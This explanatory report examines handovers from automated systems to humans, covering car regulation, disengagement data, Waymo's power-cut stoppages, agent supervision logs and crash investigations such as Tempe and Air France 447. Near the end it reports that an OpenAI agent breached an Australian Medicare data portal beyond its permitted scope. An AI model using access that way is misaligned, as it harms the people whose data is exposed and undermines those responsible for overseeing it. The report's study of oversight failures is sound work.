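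A safety case is weak in that it depends on the people who write and assess it. The carmaker chooses the evidence, and two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. Evidence about rare failures is also hard to get because it takes a very large number of takeovers. The United Kingdom has already found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them. Stefano Ammirati of the motoring federation FIA described the new rules as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

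The two approaches can be combined. Regulation 157 already does this to some extent, because carmakers must defend their overall safety approach to the technical service as well as pass tests. Fixed minimums suit the parts that are similar in every car, such as the form of the warning and when it becomes stronger. The rules could then require the carmaker to show, for each kind of exit on its list, how often the car detects it early enough to complete the wait and the stop. This would add a measured figure to Regulation 157, which now specifies only "upon detection".

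Monitoring after approval can correct a safety case that turns out to be wrong, but crashes are too rare to reveal problems quickly. The European Commission has therefore tested more frequent warning signs, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88%, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 83%. Both measure how close a car comes to hitting something, so a car driving smoothly through fog it was never tested in would look normal. Authorities would therefore also need carmakers to report exits from the validated domain, including those the car recognised late.

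## What records of systems in use show about handovers

In 2014, California began requiring companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report when a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern. The state calls these takeovers disengagements. Some companies also reported how long the driver took, so researchers have takeover times from real traffic.

*"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) analysed the data for 2014 to 2017. According to Liang and colleagues, it covered 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Even the slowest average is below the 3.61 seconds that young drivers took in one experiment when they had been reading.

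### Why test drivers respond so fast

Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, examined the first reports, from September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times. Other companies wrote entries such as "< 1 sec", which are too imprecise for estimating an average. The last column of the table assumes the same lognormal curve as the earlier estimate for readers.

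| | Takeovers after a system failure | Mean | Standard deviation | 99% have responded within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 165 | 0.83 s | 0.53 s | 2.7 s |
| Mercedes-Benz | 487 | 0.84 s | 0.90 s | 4.4 s |

The average times are almost identical, but the slowest Mercedes drivers probably took much longer than the slowest Google drivers. So even people whose job is to watch the car sometimes need several seconds to take over.

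Google's test drivers had formal training that included a rain simulator and other hazards. They stayed alert throughout and had instructions to take over as often as they felt necessary. When an alert came, they already knew the traffic around them, so most of their measured takeover time was the final movement to the controls. A customer reading a book would first have to take in the traffic, so the test drivers' times are best treated as a lower limit for that customer.

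Level 3 cars operate on motorways, but 639 of the 652 takeovers after system failures happened on ordinary streets and only 13 on motorways.

Dixit and colleagues also found that reaction times rose as the cars covered more miles, which they attribute to growing trust. Other things changed over the same months, so trust may not be the whole explanation. If trust can slow trained drivers who are paid to watch the car, it could well slow owners more.

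### What counts as a disengagement

In those first reports, Google had about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles, Mercedes-Benz had about 980, and Tesla reported none. The companies weren't counting the same thing, so the almost 900-fold difference between Google and Mercedes-Benz isn't a reliable comparison of their cars. Google reported a driver's decision to take over only if safety had required it. It then simulated what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over, and concluded that 13 of 69 such cases would have ended in a collision.

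California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) also states that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports cover testing but not ordinary use, because a company no longer has to report disengagements once it has a permit to deploy its cars.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements in the 2022 and 2023 reports. Some drivers took over out of caution when nothing was wrong, and a driver who acts early prevents the car from reaching the point where it would have requested a takeover. The 86% is therefore not the share of exits from the validated domain that the cars' detectors missed. Readers can rarely tell these cases apart, because testers gave distinct descriptions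 in only 4% of the reports.

Recordings of disengagements can show which ones were unnecessary. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a German road test of a Volkswagen van with open-source driving software, run on a suburban route in September 2025. There were 30 disengagements in 236 km, or one every 7.9 km. An expert reviewed the recording of each one and found that in six cases the van had been driving safely and legally and the driver had no need to step in. Without those six, the rate is one disengagement every 9.8 km.

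Most of the other 24 were failures to perceive or to plan. Eight times the software lost track of an object that was still there. One was a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate toward it. The van passed 312 of 316 traffic lights (98.7%) without a disengagement, but the four errors still amount to about one every six or seven rides.

Seegert and colleagues counted only takeovers that people started, because the system cannot detect when it is operating outside its limits. A person had to notice each problem, which worked because the van carried a safety driver and a software operator, and a remote operator was also watching. If they had been replaced by a passenger reading a book, many of these problems would have been silent failures.

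California has now dropped disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports mixed precautionary takeovers with real failures and gave no meaningful insight into safety. Under the new rules, companies report takeovers prompted by a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. They also report hard braking and driverless cars that become immobilised.

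The new count should include far fewer unnecessary takeovers, but it could miss exits from the validated domain. If a test driver takes over in thick fog while the sensors and software work as designed, the company could reasonably decide there was no malfunction to report. The old reports would have included that takeover, though it would have been hard to find among the unnecessary ones.

### The short commercial life of level 3

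Test drivers don't represent customers well, so the best evidence would come from level 3 cars, the only consumer product built around the takeover request. Mercedes-Benz and BMW first offered such systems in Germany for slow motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. In November 2026, the German trade magazine Autohaus reported in *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* that both companies were leaving level 3 for now, while driver-assistance systems took on more tasks and robotaxis advanced.

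The withdrawal doesn't prove that drivers can't take over safely, because carmakers also drop features that cost too much or that few people buy. Level 3 is expensive because the car needs enough backup hardware to stop itself after a fault, and it may attract few buyers because a system that works only in traffic jams gives them little time to read. Bad handovers could also put customers off, but sales figures wouldn't distinguish this from the effect of a high price. Judging safety would require data on how many takeover requests the cars issued, what share of drivers responded before the fallback began, and how often drivers then had to correct a dangerous situation.

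Many carmakers are instead concentrating on level 2+ systems. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, says these systems mimic level 3 performance and reports that makers are using them to build up data, revenue and regulatory groundwork. They appeal commercially because the maker can sell nearly the same experience as level 3 without promising to detect every exit from the validated domain.

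This could make driving less safe. The driver again has to notice every time the car leaves its validated domain, and a car that handles almost everything may leave its driver as unprepared as the participants in Victor and colleagues' test-track study.

Chinese regulators are preparing for level 3 with a new mandatory standard that specifies what the warning and the fallback must do. Makers can therefore design a car for approval without guessing what the authorities will accept. As a result, the next large body of evidence on handovers in customers' cars may come from China, if makers have to publish it.

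### Driverless taxis that ask for advice

A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel to take over, but its operator keeps people on call. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls this remote assistance. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that when a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it contacts a remote team, whose members give advice but do not take control of the car. For example, a team member might confirm that the car may cross a junction, and the car would then drive itself across.

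This avoids much of what goes wrong in a level 3 handover. Nobody has to steer within seconds of looking up, and a delay in the video link can't cause a swerve. But it works only if the car can wait safely for an answer and someone is available to give one.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo stated in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It also stated that a car that has asked for confirmation waits until somebody answers.

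This worked well at first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests for confirmation came in faster than the assistants could answer them, and cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo eventually suspended the service and had the cars pull over.

Waymo's own data show 1,593 stoppages, or about two for each car in the area, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site that covered a city hearing in March 2026. Staff at the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

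Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because each car detected a situation where its confidence was low, stopped and requested help, as its designers intended. Scerri and colleagues' first meeting assistants failed similarly, by waiting for answers that didn't come.

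### How a queue forms

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Company representatives at the hearing would not disclose the ratio of assistants to cars. Hypothetical figures can still show how a ratio that seems comfortable can leave a long queue of cars waiting for help.

Suppose N cars share c assistants. A car drives for t minutes between requests, and an assistant needs s minutes to answer one. If no car is to wait, the number of assistants must be at least

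N × s / (t + s).

With fewer assistants than that, each car gets an answer only once every N × s / c minutes, so the average wait is

N × s / c − t − s.

In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car asks an assistant for help about once every two hours on an ordinary day, and each answer takes one minute. That keeps about seven assistants busy, so a staff of 20 leaves a generous margin. If the cars ask independently of one another, 20 or more requests will arrive in the same minute only about once a month. During a power failure, however, each car has a reason to ask every five minutes, when it meets a dark traffic light.

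| Situation | Minutes between requests | Assistants | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 120 | 20 | almost none |
| Power cut | 5 | 20 | 34 minutes |
| Power cut, staff doubled | 5 | 40 | 14 minutes |
| Power cut, cars ask at one dark light in ten | 50 | 20 | almost none |

To avoid queues in the power cut without changing the cars, the company would need about 133 assistants, nearly seven times the 20 it employs.

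The real situation was probably worse than this model suggests, because waiting cars block others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocked by other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam can mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the assistants handle each request separately.

Good detection doesn't prevent delays when many systems hand over to the same person at once. When systems share an overseer, the takeover time h in the timing inequality includes the time spent in the queue as well as the person's response time, so it depends on how many other systems left their domains at the same moment. Fog over a motorway doesn't cause this delay for level 3 cars, because each has its own driver. Someone running 20 software agents could easily face it if a change to a tool they all use makes them all stop and ask within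 the same minute.

Waymo's main remedy, which applies one person's judgement to hundreds of cars, corresponds to the last row of the table. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company's Chinmay Jain said at the March hearing that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights don't need to request human guidance.

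The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that many of the confirmation requests were unnecessary, and Waymo describes them as a precaution from its early deployment. But some of the requests may have prevented a bad decision. Waymo could check this by comparing each car's proposed action with the assistant's answer, and by looking separately at the junctions where they disagreed. If the assistants almost always agreed with the car, dropping the requests would reduce safety very little.

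Cars also need an alternative to waiting in the junction. A car that has had no answer after a minute could pull over where there is room or turn away from the affected streets. An operator could also stop sending cars into the area once the queue passes a set length. Waymo let trips in progress continue so that riders would reach their destinations, but this kept cars in the area as the queue grew.

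### When software agents stop and when users interrupt

Companies that run software agents have far larger records of handovers than carmakers do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed logs from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and others from agents that customers built on its models.

In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from less than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. A user may well do something else during a turn that long, as a driver might read a book while a level 3 system drives.

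Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks got harder, its questions increased faster than users' interruptions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model can recognize its own uncertainty to some degree, but warns that the model may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Part of the increase could also have a simpler explanation, because complex tasks involve more decisions that belong to the user, and even an agent that couldn't detect its own limits would have more to ask about.

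Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct the agent or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
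| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude mostly stopped because it needed a decision or something else only the user could supply. None of its common reasons for stopping was that the task was beyond its ability. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or tell it something it didn't know. This fits the benchmark results in which agents often missed things that had gone wrong midway through a task.

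### How experienced users supervise

As people gain experience with agents, they approve individual actions less often and interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over a similar span, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, and it would be a better use of their attention than approving hundreds of harmless requests. But interruptions would increase somewhat even if users were no more watchful than before, because someone who has switched approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and has to interrupt it instead. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who gave up after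 ten, and they probably take on harder work.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The drop seems to reflect a better agent. A change in the number of interventions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent went wrong.

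Suppose experienced users interrupt 90 turns in 1,000, and 32% of those interruptions, or about 29, are corrections. The log would look the same whether the agent made a serious mistake in 30 of the 1,000 turns, in which case users caught nearly all of them, or in 150, in which case they caught about one in five.

Anthropic's records of its customers' agents show less human involvement in harder work. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but in a sample of nearly a million tool calls, that is about 8,000 actions that a person warned too late could not undo. Anthropic could not see what happened outside its own service, so some of these actions may have been tests, or a person may have checked them before they took effect.

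### Exits that leave no record

Records of handovers miss the cases where a system left its validated domain and nobody noticed. A driver reports a disengagement after deciding to take over, and a user interrupts a system after seeing something wrong. If a car enters fog it wasn't validated for and neither the car nor the driver reacts, the log shows a few more kilometres of normal driving. A fleet that recorded 100 exits from its validated domain last year, all handled well, might have had 100 in total or 1,000.

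Trends in the number of recorded exits from the validated domain can be misleading. The number can fall because the system leaves its domain less often or because its supervisors have stopped paying attention, and it can rise because a company has installed a better detector. A regulator who rewards low numbers therefore gives companies a reason to prefer a weaker detector.

Companies can estimate how many problems their records miss by reviewing periods when none were reported. Seegert and colleagues' expert reviewed only the scenes before disengagements, so the results left out any problem that the safety driver overlooked. The expert might have found some by also checking random stretches of the other driving. Companies that run AI agents can similarly check a random sample of finished tasks that no user questioned.

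A second source of information helps too. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and seeing how many turn up both times, and the same arithmetic works for exits. If a car's detector recorded A exits, a later comparison with weather data found B, and M appear in both lists, then

total exits ≈ A × B / M.

With 60 exits from the detector, 50 from the weather data and 30 in both, the estimated total is 100. The two lists together contain 80, so about 20 exits are on neither list. This assumes the two methods miss exits independently. If both tend to miss exits in light fog, the true total is higher.

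Such reviews need the raw recordings, which companies often guard closely. Waymo at first refused to disclose how many of its cars had stopped in the power cut, claiming that the number was a trade secret. A judge reprimanded the company for this, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Those cars had stopped in public view, but a company faces no such pressure to disclose data when its system leaves the validated domain unnoticed, unless a crash results.

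## What accident investigations found about missing and late warnings

After a serious crash, investigators can obtain recordings that companies otherwise keep private. They can then work out, sometimes to a tenth of a second, when the system met a situation it couldn't handle, when it warned somebody and what that person did.

### Tempe, 2018: a warning 0.2 seconds before impact

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo SUV, and a paid operator sat behind the wheel. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal blame.

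The car was inside its operational design domain. Uber allowed tests on mapped roads at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), by day or night, in any weather except heavy rain and snow. The road was mapped, dry and lit. But Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, so the car was outside its validated domain once the woman stepped into the road. Uber knew that people crossed this way, and its operators routinely met such pedestrians and trained for them.

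The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", and predicted each object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever an object's class changed, as the woman's did repeatedly, the software discarded the earlier positions and usually treated the object as standing still until its class had stayed the same for a moment.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
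|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman as a vehicle, not in the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, moving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | |
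| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

Uber had built in the one-second pause before braking because it worried about false alarms. During the pause the software could check whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over. But the car gave no alert when the pause began, so an operator who was looking elsewhere had no reason to act.

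Measured from the first radar detection, T in the timing inequality was 5.6 seconds. The detection delay d took 4.4 seconds and the signalling delay s took 1 second, leaving a time budget of 0.2 seconds. Google's trained test drivers needed 0.83 seconds on average just to take control.

The fallback was also weak, because Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and set the software to slow the car only gently if braking at that limit could not prevent a collision. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the software detected the emergency. Stopping in that distance from 43 mph (69 km/h) takes about 8.4 m/s², which is above Uber's limit but below the 9 m/s² that police calculated the car could reach on that road. Even at Uber's limit, immediate braking would have cut the impact speed from 63 to about 28 km/h. These figures are somewhat optimistic because brakes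 take a moment to build up force.

The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving, because its radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 variations and hit the woman at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

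### What the operator was doing

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. One of those glances lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

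The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking. That looks cautious, because the estimate appears to subtract the whole 2.1 seconds of a hard stop from the time to impact. A car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at a constant speed in the same time. Hard braking about 1.1 seconds before impact would therefore have been just early enough to avoid the crash, if the brakes responded at once.

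About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that the software was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. With the same response time and hard braking, a takeover request would have had to go out about 4.1 seconds before the impact to prevent the crash. By then the radar had detected the woman, but the software had changed its classification of her only twice. That probably happens with many harmless objects, so a detector sensitive enough to alert the operator at that point might have given false alarms all evening. Stronger evidence that something was wrong came in the next two seconds, when only automatic braking could still have responded in time.

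The NTSB also blamed Uber's supervision. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB cites research in which people monitoring a reliable system become worse at noticing its failures, a problem Bainbridge also described in industrial plants.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and brake without a pause even if braking could only soften the impact. It also put a second person back in each car, monitored the operators' attention as they drove, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking in time to avoid her. Uber's engineers had studied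 this crash before they changed the code, so the simulation shows that they fixed this fault but is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unfamiliar situation. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, though by then it was testing its cars at no more than 25 mph.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Uber's software detected the woman but misjudged her. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, the fault may lie a step earlier, in the software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

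Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise at all times. It relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains that Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to alert the driver when glare, fog, dust or something similar has spoiled the cameras' view. Ordinary rain and darkness are different because the car can handle them with its wipers and headlights.

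In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of this kind, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA has not published the times in seconds, so nobody outside the investigation can make a table like the one for Tempe. But people supervising automation took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds to brake in Young and Stanton's simulator, so an alert in the last second or two would have been too late for most of them. Crashes with no alert were silent failures, like those researchers have staged in driving experiments.

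Tesla began work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it told NHTSA about the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though an earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it. NHTSA is concerned that the updated detector also fails to warn drivers properly. In March, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

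Tesla has also announced a different remedy, according to NHTSA's summary of the earlier stage of the investigation. In April 2025 it introduced "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera data that it said eliminates the loss of vision caused by glare. If it works, the car could stay inside its validated domain in low sun and would need no warning. Fog and dust are harder because they block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

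### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked about nearly every delay between the system leaving its validated domain and the driver taking over.

| Time that Tesla has to report | Part of the chain |
|---|---|
| From an obstruction coming into view to the system recognising it | Detection delay (d) |
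| From detection to an alert | Signalling delay (s) |
| From an alert to the system disengaging | How long the car keeps driving while it waits for the driver |
| From the last visibility alert to the crash | Time the driver actually had |

Tesla also has to list any visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise. An honest list would be useful, but it can include only known conditions.

NHTSA also asked Tesla why it changed its "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether it tested the effect on drivers. In Zhang and colleagues' pooled experiments, drivers responded more than a second later when the signal was only visual, so removing the chime could have delayed Tesla's drivers by more time than many improvements to the detector would save.

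The agency also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real problems. Uber's one-second pause was a crude way to handle the same trade-off. Making an alert less intrusive is another, though Tesla may have removed the chime for different reasons.

According to NHTSA, the circumstances of the nine crashes also indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. One is Tesla's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believe this have little reason to take over when they can't see the road, even after an alert.

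Tesla's answers to NHTSA's questions were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the details of each crash and the work on false alarms, but not for those on delays and the missing chime. The answers do not appear to be public. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment in March, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). In its July letter, NHTSA still called the defect "alleged".

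### A fast driver and a late warning

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province, China, with its driver-assistance system on. Roadworks had closed the carriageway ahead and diverted traffic to the other side. The driver responded to a warning, but the car still hit a concrete barrier, and three people died.

Xiaomi, the maker, published a timeline a few days later. The timeline is not from an official investigation and gives times only to the nearest second.

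| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:28:17 | Alert for mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | Alert for hands off the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Car warns of an obstacle and begins to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake about a third of the way |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | Car hits the barrier; last recorded speed about 97 km/h |

The driver took over about one second after the warning, compared with an average of 2.72 seconds in the pooled experiments. Only two to four seconds passed between the warning and the impact. At 116 km/h, a car travels 32 metres during a one-second response and needs another 65 metres to stop under hard braking of 8 m/s². To stop in time, the driver therefore needed a warning at least three seconds before the barrier and had to brake fully at once. This driver braked only partly, as people often do before they understand what is in front of them.

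In this case the main weakness was the delay in detecting the roadworks. A more attentive driver might have noticed them without a warning, as level 2 systems are designed to require, but better training in responding to alerts could have saved a fraction of a second at most. An up-to-date map could have saved far more time, because the location of roadworks is known. If the car had received the map in advance, it could have planned for the exit from its validated domain and warned the driver a kilometre or more ahead.

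### Air France 447: a correct signal and a lost crew

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012. The first steps in the handover from the automation to the pilots had worked almost perfectly.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. Without reliable airspeed data, the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 with an audible warning. About a second later, one of the two co-pilots said he had the controls. The captain was resting outside the cockpit. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet and had no failure that would stop it from flying.

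The co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning began at 2:10:51 and sounded for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling it up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

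The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the handover and the impact. No driver in any of the experiments had that long to respond to an emergency. The airspeed readings were wrong for only about the first minute, and the standard procedure for such a fault was to hold a known nose angle and engine power until the readings recovered.

The chance of a response in time, q, was practically one, and the problem was pₒ, the chance of harm after the takeover. The crew could tell from the signal that the autopilot had disconnected, but not why. The BEA noted that nothing in the cockpit clearly displayed the airspeed disagreement the computers had identified. The co-pilots had also not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The crew had to take over a task they had hardly practised, a problem Bainbridge had warned of in automation generally.

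Later signals made the confusion worse. When the measured speed became extremely low, the aircraft's computers treated the data as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it would make the readings valid again and bring the warning back, which could make the co-pilot think it was a mistake.

More time by itself would probably not have saved this crew. A clear message about the cause might have, as might a fallback that held the nose angle and engine power steady for a minute while the pilots worked out what had happened. In the San Francisco power cut, detection also worked and the handover failed, but the cars, unlike the aircraft, could stop.

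### An agent that went where it had no permission

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, Information Age reported in November 2026. The agent had left its permitted scope while still working within its competence, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs might have missed the breach, as it might miss a refund above the user's limit.

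The warning also had to reach the people responsible for the portal, not only the agent's user, because only they could check what had happened to the data and close the gap. About three months passed before the government heard of the breach. The dates of the breach and the notification don't show how much of that delay came before OpenAI noticed and how much came after. The remedy depends on that split, since better monitoring shortens the time before OpenAI notices, while a legal deadline for notification shortens only the time after.

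### Why nine crashes are not a failure rate

A good case report can establish a mechanism beyond reasonable doubt. The Tempe log shows that a car can track someone for more than five seconds and still leave the operator only a fifth of a second to respond. A mechanism found in several investigations is also unlikely to be a freak event. The NTSB found driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and in California in 2018.

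The investigations do not establish how often these mechanisms operate. Before the crash, Uber's fleet had driven that route in Tempe about 50,000 times, and its operators said they often met people crossing away from crosswalks. Each of those encounters ended safely because the car responded adequately, the operator took over or the pedestrian got out of the way. Nobody investigated them, so the NTSB could not calculate how often operators prevented a crash.

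Uber's checks on its operators had the same gap. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company reviewed recordings from inside the cars and caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It kept records only of the checks that found a violation, so the 18 cases don't show whether phone use was common or rare.

Dividing the nine Tesla crashes by 3.2 million vehicles to judge safety would be a similar mistake. The result, about one in 356,000, means very little because many of those cars may seldom use FSD, and fewer still will use it in fog. The number of late or missing warnings is also unknown. If one in 100 ends in a crash, nine crashes imply 900 cases, but if one in 100,000 does, there were 900,000 and drivers coped unaided with nearly all of them.

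The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on, and the agency believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result. NHTSA is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related. By October 2025 the agency had opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) states that Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes.

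Outsiders know even less, because the public versions of federal crash records have parts removed. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from these records. Autopilot is Tesla's older driver-assistance system. A report that Autopilot or FSD was on doesn't show that the system caused the crash or that visibility was a factor.

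Some of the data NHTSA has requested could turn the cases into rates. It asked for the distance driven each month in each mode and the number of times the detector was right and wrong in Tesla's tests. The distances would give crashes per kilometre with FSD on, but not per kilometre in fog. The test results would give the share of poor-visibility scenes that the detector missed, if the scenes resembled real roads.

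Investigators can also look for successful handovers. The BEA examined other flights on which Airbus crews lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude and kept control of the aircraft. Those flights showed that the fault was survivable, and the BEA compared what their crews did with what happened on Flight 447. Airlines and manufacturers already had reports of those events. For cars, someone would have to collect records of drives on which an alert came late and the driver still took over safely.
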